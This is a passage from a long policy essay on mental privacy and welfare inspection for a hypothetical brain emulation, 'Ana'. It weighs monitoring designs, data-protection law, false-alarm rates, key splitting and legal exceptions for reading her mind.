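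Some theorists would go further and let a directive bind people who still have capacity, which Gergel and colleagues call the most controversial version. Ana might want this if she knows that she hides misery well enough to fool any assessor. That is a serious reason, and if she can cancel the directive whenever she is competent, she will sometimes be left to suffer. But most of the survey's respondents seemed to assume that a directive would apply only after they had lost the ability to decide. And if competent people could sign away their right to refuse, every host would have a reason to include that waiver in its standard form.

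## Proportionality and data minimisation in reading welfare

Ana's directive lets the agency see an hourly distress score for two days of her own time. She could have offered less, such as a button to press when she wants help, or more, such as her entire log. European law has two ways to decide how much is enough. Courts use the proportionality test when the authorities interfere with a right such as privacy, and data-protection law limits what anyone may collect about a person and how long they may keep it. Neither determines when an agency may start monitoring her without consent, which is the subject of the next section.

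### Four stages

Courts divide the proportionality test in different ways, but it usually has four stages. The interference must have a legitimate aim. It must be suitable, meaning it helps to achieve that aim. It must be necessary, meaning nothing less intrusive would work as well. Finally, the benefit must outweigh the harm to the person.

The company might defend its log as a way to find out whether Ana is suffering. That aim is legitimate, but the log's suitability is less certain, because a model that omits hormones and arousal, as Eon's fly model largely does, may contain nothing that tracks how she feels. The log probably fails the necessity test if an alarm would detect the same distress. If only a complete log could detect a very rare kind of suffering, a court would still have to decide whether detecting it justified recording everything she thinks.

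The company could make the test much easier to pass by describing its aim vaguely. If the aim is "Ana's welfare", almost any fact about her is useful, and no smaller set of facts works as well. A specific aim, such as "to detect severe distress within an hour", makes most of the log irrelevant.

The European Court of Human Rights used this test in *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), when it ruled against a police database that kept unconvicted people's DNA and fingerprints indefinitely. ECHR Blog's *DNA Retention Struck Down* (2008) adds that British law allowed this even if the person asked the police to destroy the material. The judges accepted that the database served the legitimate aim of fighting crime, but objected that the power was "blanket and indiscriminate", since the police could keep samples regardless of how serious the offence was or how old the suspect was.

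A narrower rule was workable, because Scotland had one. According to EDRi's *ECHR decided against the UK DNA Database*, Scottish police could keep an unconvicted person's samples for three years if they had suspected that person of certain sexual or violent offences.

The company's log is at least as indiscriminate as the database, since it covers good days and bad ones and has no end date. The company could reply that the police kept DNA to protect other people, whereas it keeps the log to protect Ana. That difference matters while engineers are trying to trace a fault in her, but it doesn't explain why the company still needs the record of an ordinary day three years ago.

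Bulk interception is a closer comparison in one respect, because the intelligence services collect first and decide later what to examine. Ní Loideáin (2021), in *Bulk Surveillance*, defines it as monitoring the private communications of vast numbers of people, perhaps millions. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that the UK's system violated the right to privacy, but it didn't rule out bulk interception. Milford (2021) explains that governments have wide discretion over what kind of system they need but less over its safeguards, which the court assesses against eight criteria. These roughly cover the grounds for interception, who authorises it, how officials select, use and share the material, how long they keep it, and who supervises them.

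The court reasoned that the intrusion grows as officials move from collecting messages to examining them, so it required "end-to-end safeguards". The UK system lacked independent authorisation, and warrant applications didn't have to state the categories of "selectors", the search terms officials would use to pick out messages. Voorhoof (2021) notes that the UK had updated its surveillance rules in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 before the judgment.

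In Ana's case, the program run on her state acts as a selector. Programs that search for pain or for disloyalty to the company could use the same file, so an independent body should approve the program as well as the access.

The welfare agency's best argument for the full log is that it needs bulk collection for the same reason intelligence services do, because it can't search for suffering it doesn't yet know about. But the agency can ask Ana how she is, whereas an intelligence service can't ask a suspected terrorist whether he is planning an attack. The court also gave governments wide discretion in matters of national security, and a welfare agency shouldn't expect as much.

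Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) objects that the court no longer treats access to stored data as "a separate and further interference" with privacy. This weakness in the judgment matters more for emulations than for emails, because a host has to hold Ana's state to run her. If lawful storage did much to justify access, she would begin with much of her privacy already lost. Each reading of her state should need its own justification.

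### Only what the purpose requires

If Ana is a natural person, she also has rights under the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016). Three principles in Article 5 are directly relevant to her logs, and they bind companies as well as the authorities.

Purpose limitation means an organisation must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. If the company saves Ana's state to restore her after a crash, it can't search the same file for hints about what she would buy.

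Data minimisation means that the data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. *Principles of Data Protection*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, is stricter and tells organisations to process personal data only if they couldn't reasonably achieve the purpose by other means. The word "adequate" also sets a minimum. A distress score too crude to detect most agony would reveal little about Ana, but it would fail this principle because it couldn't serve its purpose.

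Storage limitation means an organisation may keep data in a form that identifies someone only as long as the purpose requires. A complete record of Ana's state always identifies her, so removing her name wouldn't let the company keep it longer.

Minimisation can limit the number of copies of Ana that the company keeps, but not the data used to run her, because the computer needs every variable. To recover from a crash, the company might need last night's backup and a few older ones in case the fault went unnoticed, but it doesn't need 86,400 records a day.

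Article 5 makes a large exception for scientific research, though, which lets an organisation reuse data and keep them for longer if it adopts suitable safeguards. A company that wanted to keep every log forever could claim, with some justification, to be a research project on the first emulations. A law written for emulations should require Ana's separate consent to research, as Chile's Supreme Court did for Girardi's recordings.

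Regulators have begun to apply these principles to brain data. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its *TechDispatch on Neurodata* (2024) explains that necessity requires evidence that the measure works and is less intrusive than other ways of reaching the same goal. The EDPS warns that this may be hard to show for neural data, because laboratory accuracy often doesn't carry over to ordinary life and poor statistical methods produce false positives.

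The EDPS also cites its earlier joint opinion with the EU's national regulators that using AI to infer people's emotions is "highly undesirable" and should be banned, except for certain health and research uses with safeguards. A distress monitor infers emotions, though it could plausibly qualify as a health use if it only alerted someone who could help. The company couldn't rely on that exception to find out which of its products cheered Ana up.

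The Convention 108 committee has been turning its expert paper on neural data, which was the most promising international document for Ana, into guidelines. The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Data Protection in the context of neuroscience and neurotechnologies* (2026) list emotion recognition among the inferences that may pose heightened risks, alongside the decoding of what someone sees or means. The February draft would therefore treat a distress score as sensitive in its own right, even if the score only summarises other sensitive data. Much of the draft's wording was still in brackets, and according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2026), the committee asked for another version in June and planned to adopt the guidelines in November.

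In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office is still writing its guidance. It commissioned a citizens' jury of 20 people, whose report came out in July 2026. The jurors were surprised to learn that brain data don't automatically get the extra legal protection given to health data, according to Mondaq's *Neurodata On The Regulatory Radar*. heise online's *No to black mirror fantasies* reports advice that emphasises limits on access by the authorities, allowing it only under strict legal conditions and with judicial oversight.

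### Five ways to watch over Ana

The agency could monitor Ana in at least five ways, which differ in how much they reveal and in what they would miss.

| Design | Read from her state | Who sees what | What they keep | Suffering it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report only | Nothing | The agency sees her answers | Her answers | Anything she hides, can't express or feels between questions |
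| An alarm she triggers | Only whether she has pressed a simulated button | The agency learns that she wants help | The time of each press | Distress that leaves her too confused, frightened or resigned to press it |
| An automatic one-bit alarm | The variables that a program needs to estimate distress | The agency sees an alarm or nothing | The time of each alarm | Distress below the threshold, or of a kind the program can't recognise |
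| Periodic welfare scores | The same variables, at set times | The agency sees a number | The series of numbers | Distress between readings, or of a kind the program can't recognise |
| Full continuous logging | Everything | The company sees everything, and so does anyone it lets in | Everything | Distress that nobody looks for or no decoder can recognise |

The first two designs depend on Ana being able to send a message, so the company mustn't be able to block it. An emulation who never presses the button may also be happy or may have forgotten that it exists. The agency could reduce this problem by having Ana confirm once a day that she is all right, which would reveal almost nothing about her mind. If she doesn't confirm, the agency could send someone to talk to her.

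One bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question, is the least an automatic system could release, provided that the agency can't choose the question. If the agency can move the threshold, it can find her exact distress score, a whole number from 0 to 10, with at most four answers. Each answer to "Is it above this number?" can roughly halve the 11 possibilities, and $2^4 = 16$ is more than 11. If the agency could also change the program, it could use one bit to learn whether she is thinking about her sister. The threshold and the program should therefore stay fixed unless the independent body approves a change.

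Periodic scores reveal more together than individually. A year of scores might show that Ana is miserable every Sunday evening, and anyone who knew that her sister calls on Sundays could guess that the calls are the cause. Scores are most useful when they are collected for a short period to answer a definite question, such as whether a repair has worked.

The one advantage of full logging is that it preserves evidence. If the company tortured Ana in March and edited out the memory in April, the log might be the only proof. But the company would also control the log. It would be better to keep an encrypted record of the last hour of her state, overwrite it continuously, and preserve it only after an alarm.

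The necessity stage alone doesn't settle which of these designs to use. It rules out a measure if a less intrusive one works equally well, and the button doesn't work as well as the automatic alarm for someone too confused to press it. The choice therefore depends on balancing. For Ana in good health, the button and the daily confirmation should be enough unless she wants more. An automatic alarm is worth the extra intrusion if confusion is a serious risk. It is hard to think of a welfare purpose that would justify keeping the full log.

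### When most alarms are false

An automatic alarm system can be accurate even though most of its alarms are false. In a hypothetical example, a program makes one million checks on emulations, and the emulation is in severe distress in 0.1 percent of them. The program raises the alarm in 95 percent of those cases (its sensitivity) and raises no alarm in 99 percent of the others (its specificity).

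| | Severe distress | No severe distress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| No alarm | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The chance that an alarm is true is

$$\frac{950}{950 + 9{,}990} \approx 0.087$$

or about 9 percent. The program makes few mistakes per check, but there are 999 times as many chances to raise a false alarm as a true one.

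If every alarm opened the full record, officials would read the minds of nearly 10,000 emulations who weren't in severe distress to find 950 who were. They would still miss 50. Lowering the threshold would catch some of those 50 but produce more false alarms. For half of the alarms to be true at the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to rise to about 99.9 percent.

An alarm should therefore lead to a conversation. If somebody asks Ana whether she is all right and she says that she was watching a horror film, the matter can end there. If this second check were as accurate as the first, it would confirm about 900 true alarms and 100 false ones out of the 10,940, so 90 percent of the confirmed cases would be real. It would also dismiss about 48 true alarms.

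This calculation works only if the two checks make different mistakes. Running the same program again on the same data would repeat the error, and a second program trained on the same examples might not do much better. A conversation is a good second check because it uses another kind of evidence, though it will miss someone who hides her misery from people.

The result also depends heavily on which emulations the program checks. After a storage error, 20 percent of checks might involve severe distress, instead of 0.1 percent. Out of 1,000 such checks, the same program would raise 190 true alarms and 8 false ones, so 96 percent of its alarms would be true. Monitoring one damaged emulation for two days may therefore be easy to justify, even if it is hard to justify monitoring every emulation all the time.

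### A thousand times faster

A host that wanted to collect less data might simply check less often. This works badly if Ana runs faster than a biological person. At 1,000 times human speed, an hour between checks is

$$\frac{1{,}000 \text{ hours}}{24 \text{ hours per day}} \approx 42 \text{ days}$$

of her life. She could fall into agony just after one check and suffer for six weeks before the next. Even the company's log, with a record every second, would skip nearly 17 minutes of her experience between records.

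To check her once per hour of her own time, the program would have to run every 3.6 seconds, or 24,000 times a day. At the specificity in the last example, it would raise about 240 false alarms a day, or one every six minutes. A human official who took ten minutes to respond to each one would leave her waiting for a week of her own time, and alarms would arrive faster than the official could handle them.

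The company could slow Ana to human speed whenever the alarm went off, so that a person could talk to her. But if the people she knows are also emulations running at 1,000 times human speed, she would miss 42 days of their lives during an hour's conversation with an official. With a false alarm every six minutes, she would hardly ever run at full speed. It would be better for the company to respond first at her own speed, perhaps through an automated question or another emulation she trusts, and to slow her down only if that failed.

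Minimisation depends less on how often Ana is checked than on how much each check reveals, who receives the result and what they keep. A program that checks her every 3.6 seconds, releases nothing unless it finds severe distress and deletes its inputs at once gives the agency much less information than a single monthly download of her full state.

Storage limits need the same adjustment. The hospitals that used Oxevision kept video for between 24 and 72 hours. If Ana ran at 1,000 times human speed, a 24-hour limit would let the company hold nearly three years of her life.

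### A password for inner speech

Researchers have already let one person control a decoder with a silent password. Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, worked with four people who could no longer speak intelligibly because of a stroke or motor neurone disease. Each had tiny electrodes in a part of the brain involved in producing speech. Three imagined saying sentences shown on a screen, and a decoder turned their inner speech into text in real time.

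Decoding accuracy varies between people. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the decoder got between 14 and 33 percent of the words wrong, depending on the participant. With 125,000 words, which two participants tried, it got between 26 and 54 percent wrong. *Representation of internal speech by single neurons in human supramarginal gyrus* describes an earlier experiment with eight possible words, in which a decoder averaged 79 percent accuracy for one participant and 23 percent for the other, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing.

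The 2025 team also found traces of inner speech that they hadn't asked for. When two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, without being told to count in words, the decoder produced numbers that tended to rise as the count went on. When the researchers asked people to think about things such as a favourite quotation, the output was mostly gibberish. They decided not to publish it, partly because they couldn't tell whether it reflected the participants' thoughts and partly to protect the participants' mental privacy.

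To stop unintended output, the researchers programmed the decoder to suppress everything until it detected the keyword "chittychittybangbang", which people rarely think by accident. One participant, a 68-year-old woman, silently said 40 sentences with the keyword and the same 40 without it. The system responded correctly in 79 of these 80 trials (98.75 percent). With so few trials, the true figure could plausibly be as low as 93 percent. The team also trained a decoder for attempted speech to treat inner speech as silence, but tested it only on recordings.

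The keyword let the participant control the decoder's output, which is valuable for someone who relies on it to talk. But the electrodes kept recording, and the decoder kept processing her inner speech, because otherwise it couldn't have recognised the keyword. Whoever ran the software could have removed the block by changing the code.

Ana could trigger an alarm by thinking a keyword, but somebody would have to decode her inner speech all day to detect it. She could press a simulated button on her wall instead, which would require no decoding. The keyword makes sense only if a fault leaves her unable to move or speak.

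The differences between participants also suggest that a distress monitor trained on other emulations might work badly on Ana, so engineers would have to test it on her. They would need to know when she was distressed, and the best evidence would be what she told them. Even the automatic designs therefore depend on self-report at first.

### Locks on somebody else's computer

The company could limit its own access by computing the distress score in a sealed program, encrypting the stored copies of Ana with a key that no single party holds, and recording every access in a log that the company can't secretly alter.

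**Local computation** means processing data close to where they originate and sending on only the result. In one of the EDPS's fictional examples, a school keeps pupils' raw brain recordings on its own server and sends only aggregated, anonymous data to a cloud service. The EDPS notes that storage close to the sensors typically allows greater control over the data. A headset user's data could stay on her own phone. Ana's simulated neurons run on the company's computer, so local computation keeps her raw state from the agency but not from the company.

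**Split keys** prevent one party from opening a file alone. The simplest version uses a straight line. Let the secret key be the number $k$, choose a random slope $a$, and draw the line

$$f(x) = k + ax$$

If $k = 7$ and $a = 3$, the points at $x = 1$, $2$ and $3$ are 10, 13 and 16. The company, the agency and Ana's lawyer each get one point. Any two of them can draw the line and read off $k$ where $x = 0$. One point alone isn't enough to find $k$, because a line through it could start from any value of $k$. Real systems do the same thing with very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock.

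Ana would presumably like to hold a share herself, but she can't keep a secret from a host that can read her memory. If she memorised her number, a good enough decoder could find it in her state. Someone outside the company, such as her sister or her lawyer, has to hold it for her and never tell her the number.

Access logs can be made hard to forge by including in each entry a short digital fingerprint of the entry before it. Anyone who alters an old entry then has to change all the later ones too. If an outside auditor regularly receives the latest fingerprint, the company can't change earlier entries without the auditor noticing.

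A host that controls the hardware can get around all of these safeguards. Encryption protects Ana's backups, but an ordinary computer has to decrypt her state to run her, and the company can copy it from memory at that moment. A technician who copied the memory without going through the logging system would leave no entry in the access log. The company could also disconnect the alarm, or feed the sealed program a recording of a calm day while Ana was in agony. It could also run a second Ana on a secret machine and read her as much as it liked.

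Some processors make this harder by encrypting the memory and issuing a signed statement of which program is running. This would stop a curious employee and many hackers. It is less reliable against an owner with physical access and plenty of time, and security researchers have broken several such systems. Ana would also have to trust the manufacturer.

These locks are still worth having, because most misuse of data is probably opportunistic, and a company that has to tamper with a processor can't later call it an accident. But they need people to check them. The Council of Europe's draft recommends outside bodies with powers to audit and investigate. For emulations, those powers would have to include entering the data centre unannounced and counting the machines. An inspector could also test the alarm by feeding it a recording of severe distress, provided by an emulation who had agreed to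 this use, and checking whether anyone responded. Nobody would have to suffer for the test, because the program can analyse a recording without running the emulation.

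## Which welfare exceptions to mental privacy are justified

A company running Ana as an emulation could torture her without a neighbour hearing or a doctor finding bruises. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) point out that someone could imprison, mistreat, copy or murder a digital mind inside a single computer, and they suggest that such minds may need something like child protective services. If the company ran Ana at 1,000 times normal speed, it could put her through a year of agony in under nine hours. It could then restore the previous day's backup, and she would remember none of it when her sister called in the morning. A mental privacy right that kept inspectors away from Ana might therefore mainly protect the company.

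### Her privacy and the company's secrets

Ana's privacy covers what she thinks and feels, but not what the company does to her, such as how many copies of her it runs, when it paused or edited her, and what signals it sent to her simulated senses. The company might still cite her privacy to turn an inspector away, much as a bad care home might cite its residents' privacy to keep out a journalist. But if the company's records show six hours of input from a burning hand, an inspector can order the company to stop without learning anything about Ana's quarrel with her sister.

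Most of the reasons for inspection only justify opening the company's records. The company has complete power over Ana, works out of public view, profits from keeping her quiet and can destroy evidence, but none of this justifies reading her thoughts. The only reason to inspect Ana herself is to find suffering that the records wouldn't show, perhaps because a fault in the model is causing it, or because she is miserable and has told nobody.

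Prisons and other closed institutions already have an inspection regime that works roughly this way. Under the UN's *Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture* (Centre for International Law, 2002), independent inspectors regularly visit places of detention. They can find out how many people each place holds and how they are treated. They can also choose whom to see and interview detainees without witnesses, but the treaty gives them no power to make a detainee talk. No official may punish a detainee for what she tells the inspectors, whether it is true or false, and the inspectors may not publish personal data without her express consent.

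It would need changes before it could protect Ana. It covers private institutions only if the authorities ordered, prompted or tolerated the detention, so a company that merely refused to transfer her might fall outside it. It also entitles visitors to all information about how an institution treats its detainees, which could include Ana's entire log unless the drafters excluded it.

The private interview is much harder to arrange. If it took place on the company's servers, the log would record it. An inspector could move Ana to his own machine, but she would return with a memory of the interview that the company could read, and the ban on reprisals would then give her very little protection. This part of the inspection therefore depends on her mental privacy. Either the company must be unable to read her afterwards, or she must stay with another host until the investigation ends.

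Inspecting the company also won't reveal machines it has hidden. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) tentatively suggests monitoring energy use to find secret emulation labs. That might reveal a building full of servers, but probably not one extra copy of Ana among thousands of legitimate emulations.

### Three positions

Some people would allow inspection only if the emulation consents at the time. A competent patient may refuse even life-saving treatment, so it would be strange to give an emulation less control over its mind than a patient has over her body.

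Inspectors are also dangerous. Chomanski stresses that whoever makes and enforces the rules will, on average, be as selfish and ignorant as the hosts. He cites several studies in which mandatory reporting and child-protection investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing. He would rather let emulations earn money and hire competing protection agencies, which would have a financial reason to look after them because dissatisfied customers could leave.

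Better security could remove some of the need for inspection. *Secure homes for digital people*, a blog post, describes an encrypted "home" in which a digital person could run without the host being able to read or alter her. The host could still pause her or restart an old copy, though a small piece of trusted hardware that counted her steps could prevent unauthorised restarts. The basic method would slow her down by a factor of roughly ten billion. The author wouldn't be surprised if better methods eventually reduced this factor to two, but also finds 10,000 quite plausible. A reply in the post's comments calls physical control of one's own hardware "plan A". Anders Sandberg, quoted by Chomanski, similarly proposes that emulations should own their hardware or have legal protection for it.

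The consent-only position is weakest when Ana can't answer. If a fault leaves her screaming and unable to understand a question, a strict consent rule would leave her in that state, and an encrypted home would keep her rescuers out. Chomanski's market has a similar problem, because someone in agony can't look for a new agency, and someone whose host blocks her messages can't hire one at all.

Others would allow inspection whenever it is likely to prevent serious suffering. If you heard screams from a neighbour's flat, you wouldn't wait for written permission to go in, and a distress score reveals less than a look around someone's home. One way to state the rule is to inspect whenever

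$$p \times s > c$$

where p is the chance that the reading prevents the suffering, s is how bad the suffering would be, and c is how bad the reading is for Ana. The formula looks cautious, but very little would satisfy it. If agony is 10,000 times as bad for her as one reading, a chance of just over one in 10,000 is enough. In the previous section's example, one check in 1,000 found an emulation in severe distress, so the rule would justify checking everybody all the time. Its supporters can reply that living under permanent inspection costs far more than a single reading. That's true, but nobody knows how much more, and the officials who want to inspect would probably be the ones estimating it.

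The case for routine inspection is that nobody outside would notice if an emulation were suffering. Child protection relies on teachers, doctors and neighbours to notice that something is wrong. An emulation may have none of them, so an agency that waited for grounds for suspicion might be waiting for evidence that only an inspection could produce. Authorities already inspect restaurant kitchens without suspecting wrongdoing, and a host that chooses to run a person who depends on it for everything has little reason to object to being inspected on the same basis.

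Bostrom and Shulman describe a way to make routine inspection more private. A digital inspector would have full access to a computer, report whether it had found a crime and then discard its memories of everything else. Its source code could be public for anyone to check. This design would prevent leaks, but the inspector would still have learned about Ana's quarrel. Most people would mind a stranger reading their diary even if he would certainly forget it by the evening. A simple program that computes a distress score without understanding anything is less intrusive.

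The disagreement depends on three questions.

| Question | Present consent only | When likely to prevent serious suffering | Routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| May a competent person choose to suffer unseen? | Yes | Not if the suffering is serious | No, because the host can influence her choice |
| Will there be outside signs of suffering? | Often enough | Often enough to justify looking | Rarely |
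| Who is likelier to abuse their power? | Inspectors may be as bad as hosts | Hosts, mostly | Hosts |

The consent-only position is stronger on the first question, as medical law recognises, and routine inspection is stronger on the second, at least for abuse by the host. On the third, nobody has any evidence about hosts and inspectors of emulations, so lawmakers would be sensible to distrust both. Inspectors should therefore visit every host routinely, but read a competent emulation only if she agrees. She should give her answer to an inspector in private, since a host with something to hide would want her to refuse. Every host should also have to offer a sealed distress alarm, and each competent emulation should decide whether to use it.

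### What existing exceptions would allow

The GDPR lets an organisation use personal data without consent when necessary to protect someone's "vital interests". *Vital interests*, guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, explains that this generally means matters of life and death. In its example, a worker collapses with a severe allergic reaction, and her employer tells the ambulance crew about her health. The ground doesn't apply if something less intrusive would reasonably protect the person. For health data, the person must also be physically or legally incapable of consenting, so nobody can use this ground to override a competent refusal.

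That is the right approach to refusals, but like UNESCO's emergency clause, it doesn't cover severe suffering that isn't life-threatening. A law for emulations should treat severe suffering as a vital interest in its own right.

The UK's *Data Protection Act 2018* has a much broader exception for safeguarding. It allows the use of sensitive data without consent to protect children, and adults "at risk", from neglect or from physical, mental or emotional harm. The use must be necessary for reasons of substantial public interest. The exception also applies only if the person can't consent, nobody could reasonably be expected to obtain consent, or asking for it would undermine the protection. An adult is at risk if there is reasonable cause to suspect that she needs care and support, faces harm or neglect, and can't protect herself because of those needs.

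Nearly every emulation might meet this definition all the time. Ana, for example, needs the company to keep her running, could easily come to harm and can't defend herself. An exception written for a minority of adults would then cover nearly all emulations. To avoid this, each exception should depend on something that has happened, such as a fault or an unexplained silence, and not on her being an emulation.

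### Six candidates

The table proposes rules for six situations. The time limits are illustrative and are measured in Ana's subjective time. In every case, the agency should tell her afterwards what it read and delete anything it had no right to. Nobody should be able to use that material against her.

| Situation | Who may authorise it | What they may read | When it ends | Further remedy for misuse |
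|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent severe suffering, with no time to ask her | The agency's duty officer, with a judge's review afterwards | Her distress score | As soon as someone can ask her, or after an hour unless a judge extends it | Compensation from the agency |
| Loss of capacity | A decision-maker independent of the company | Her distress score, and the damaged part of her raw state for repairs | When she recovers, or on a fixed date if that comes first | A court can stop the reading and compensate her |
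| Inability to communicate | The duty officer at first, then Ana | Only the answers she deliberately sends | When she has another way to answer | Prosecution of anyone who decodes other thoughts |
| Suspected abuse by the company | A judge | The company's records, and nothing from Ana without her consent unless there is proof of an edit | When the investigation closes | Exclusion of the inspector from future cases |
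| First days after start-up | The legislature, through the host's licence | An alarm that reveals only whether she is in severe distress | When she can answer, or after seven days in total | Loss of the licence |
| General welfare research | Ana and an independent review board | Only what she agreed to | When she withdraws | Deletion of any decoder trained on data she didn't agree to share |

**Imminent suffering** justifies a faster procedure, but it doesn't override a refusal. Suppose Ana breaks off in the middle of a call to her sister and the servers log a memory fault. The duty officer shouldn't have to find a judge before inspecting her, just as an ambulance crew doesn't look for a relative before treating an unconscious man. But if Ana had calmly said that the next few hours would be dreadful and she wanted to get through them alone, the officer would have to respect that.

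**Loss of capacity** is the clearest case for an exception because the emulation cannot currently make a competent decision that inspection would override. The exception still requires a capacity assessment and a search for the emulation's earlier wishes, as described in the section on capacity law.

**Inability to communicate** is a different problem, because Ana may be thinking clearly. A fault might have cut the connection between her speech areas and her simulated mouth. She can still consent if someone gives her another way to answer, such as a simulated button. If she can't press it, engineers could decode a deliberate signal, such as silently repeating one word for yes and another for no. Like detecting the keyword in the speech experiment, this requires processing some of her inner speech, but it lets her decide whether to allow any further reading. The officer should first ask whether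 she wants the decoder left on.

**Suspected abuse** is the case in which many people would most want to read Ana's mind, but existing protection law gives little support for doing so. Under the *Children Act 1989*, an English court can order a child's removal to a safe place if there is reasonable cause to believe that the child is otherwise likely to suffer significant harm. The order usually lasts up to eight days and can be extended once, by up to seven. The court can also direct a medical or psychiatric examination, but a child who understands enough to make an informed decision can refuse it. The authorities can therefore enter the home and remove the child from danger, but they do not have the same power to examine the child's mind.

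The line is even clearer in Scottish law for adults. The contents list of the *Adult Support and Protection (Scotland) Act 2007* has separate entries for visits, interviews, medical examinations and the examination of records. Protection orders under the Act include orders to remove the adult and to ban another person from a place. Under section 35, reproduced in *Consent of adult at risk* (2007), a judge may override the adult's known refusal of such an order only if the judge reasonably believes that someone has unduly pressured her and that nothing she would agree to could protect her. Under the Scottish Government's code of practice, the council must prove the pressure if the adult has capacity. But according to *Protection orders and visits* (2007), a refusal to take part in an interview or a medical examination can never be overridden.

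The same approach would work well for Ana. If she says she wants to stay with the company and the agency can prove that the company frightened her into saying so, a judge could move her to another host or lock the company out of her files, but the agency still couldn't read her. Moving her would involve copying her entire raw state, so the order should forbid anyone from decoding it during the transfer and require the company to delete the copies it kept.

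In **the first days**, no one can yet ask Ana what she wants. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg warns that flawed early scans could produce brain-damaged emulations whom we would have a duty to look after. A brief compulsory alarm is reasonable, even if Ana's original never agreed to one. The seven days must include any restarts, because otherwise the company could restart her from the same file every week and keep her in her first days forever.

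Teo couldn't have answered after seven days, or for a long time afterward. A baby needs somebody to watch over him, so a guardian independent of the host should decide whether to keep the alarm, and hand that decision to Teo as he becomes able to make it. The alarm would alert the guardian to Teo's distress, as crying does, but it wouldn't give the staff any reason to read the rest of his thoughts.

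**General research** is valuable because nobody can build a reliable distress alarm without studying emulations in distress. But it mainly helps others, and medicine doesn't let researchers enroll a competent patient without her consent just because studying her would be useful, so Ana's consent is essential. A review board could catch some bad studies, though Chomanski cites work showing that researchers lack good ways to measure whether such boards protect anyone.

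Copying makes consent to research less reassuring. A company could find one unusually compliant emulation and run 10,000 copies of her, all of whom would probably agree to everything. Bostrom and Shulman raise a similar worry about work and argue that informed consent doesn't reliably protect minds in such cases. The review board should therefore control how many copies a study may start and consider what will happen to the copies when the study ends.

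### Protecting other people

Reading Ana to protect her sister may sometimes be justified, but it isn't a welfare exception, because Ana loses privacy for her sister's benefit. The GDPR's vital-interests ground does cover danger to another person. According to the ICO, it might allow the use of a parent's data to save a child, but organisations should generally rely on another ground if one is available. For Ana, the other ground would normally be a search warrant, subject to the protection for silence discussed earlier.

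The agency should keep welfare checks separate from police searches, even when both involve the same file. If an official who checked Ana for pain could pass on whatever else he saw, the police would have an incentive to claim concern for her welfare whenever they wanted to search her. A narrow exception for an immediate threat to someone's life would be reasonable, since doctors can often break confidentiality in similar circumstances.

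Bostrom and Shulman also raise the possibility of "mind crime", in which an AI creates conscious beings within its own mind and abuses them. They think rules protecting such beings may therefore have to cover private thought. This is a poor reason to read Ana's mind, because people presumably don't create a second conscious person when they imagine one. If she ran an emulated mouse on a simulated computer in her living room, she would be its host, and an inspector could examine the computer without reading her mind.

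### Would the exceptions grow?

Privacy advocates would expect even these exceptions to turn into general surveillance, and UK data-protection law provides some evidence for that. The 2018 safeguarding exception concerned sensitive data. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added "recognised legitimate interest", a new legal basis for using personal data for purposes that include safeguarding. It took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *ICO Issues Guidance on Recognized Legitimate Interest* (2026). The ICO's *Recognised legitimate interest* explains that an organisation relying on this basis doesn't have to weigh the person's rights against the purpose, because that balancing is already built into the law. The ICO's *Safeguarding compatibility condition* describes a further rule that helps organisations reuse data they collected for something else.

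These changes don't amount to general surveillance. The ICO's *Safeguarding condition* still requires organisations to use data in a targeted and proportionate way, and to stop relying on this basis once the person is no longer vulnerable. Organisations also need a separate justification for using health data. A charity that notices signs of neglect should be able to call the council without getting legal advice first. But each change makes it easier to act without consent, and emulations might count as vulnerable for as long as they run.

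The comparison with child protection is only partly reassuring. English courts have been able to order emergency removals for decades, and the authorities haven't put a camera in every nursery. One reason is probably that installing and monitoring the cameras would be very expensive. Reading every emulation could be cheap, because the host already holds the data and a program can monitor it. The law would have to replace the limits that expense now imposes. It could split the decryption key, so that the agency needs a second party's help for each reading, and make every authorisation expire. The agency should also publish how often it used each exception and how often it found someone in distress. If it read 5,000 emulations in a year and found three in distress, legislators would have a good reason to narrow the exception.

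A later legislature could still abolish the limits. But it could also abolish a ban on all exceptions, and such a ban would leave emulations like the confused Ana without help in the meantime.

### When she says she is happy

If the company edits Ana so that she tells every inspector she is content, private interviews and her distress button become useless. It may then seem that only someone who reads her mind can protect her.

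If the company's edit changed only what she says and left her suffering, reading her distress score could reveal this. If the edit made her truly content, her score would be low too, and an inspector who read it would learn nothing she hadn't already told him. The company has still wronged her in that case, because the edit itself violates her mental integrity.

In both cases, an inspector could look for the edit first. Ana's next state should follow from her present state and whatever reaches her from outside:

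$$\text{state}_{t+1} = F(\text{state}_t, \text{input}_t)$$

Here F is the program that runs her, and the inputs include any random numbers it uses. If somebody changes a variable, the next state no longer follows. The controller in *Secure homes for digital people* signs her state after each step and checks the signature before the next one, so it would reject a state that the company had altered in between. A tamper-resistant processor could run Ana with the same check and without the computation-heavy encryption, though a determined owner might break the processor's protection. An inspector can learn from the check that someone changed her, but nothing about what she was thinking.

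An inspector might also be able to prove an edit by rerunning a saved state and comparing the results, but this should be a last resort. Bostrom and Shulman think that two runs of the same program produce twice as much experience as one, so replaying an hour of torture to prove it happened could torture someone for another hour.

Ana's refusal is poor evidence of what she wants once there is proof of an edit that could have affected her answers. Scottish law would still forbid an examination, but a person who bullies someone in Scotland can only frighten them into refusing, whereas the company can directly change what Ana wants. A judge should therefore be able to authorise a single distress reading even if she objects. If the score is high, the judge can move her to another host and have independent engineers try to repair the damage, neither of which requires decoding her thoughts.

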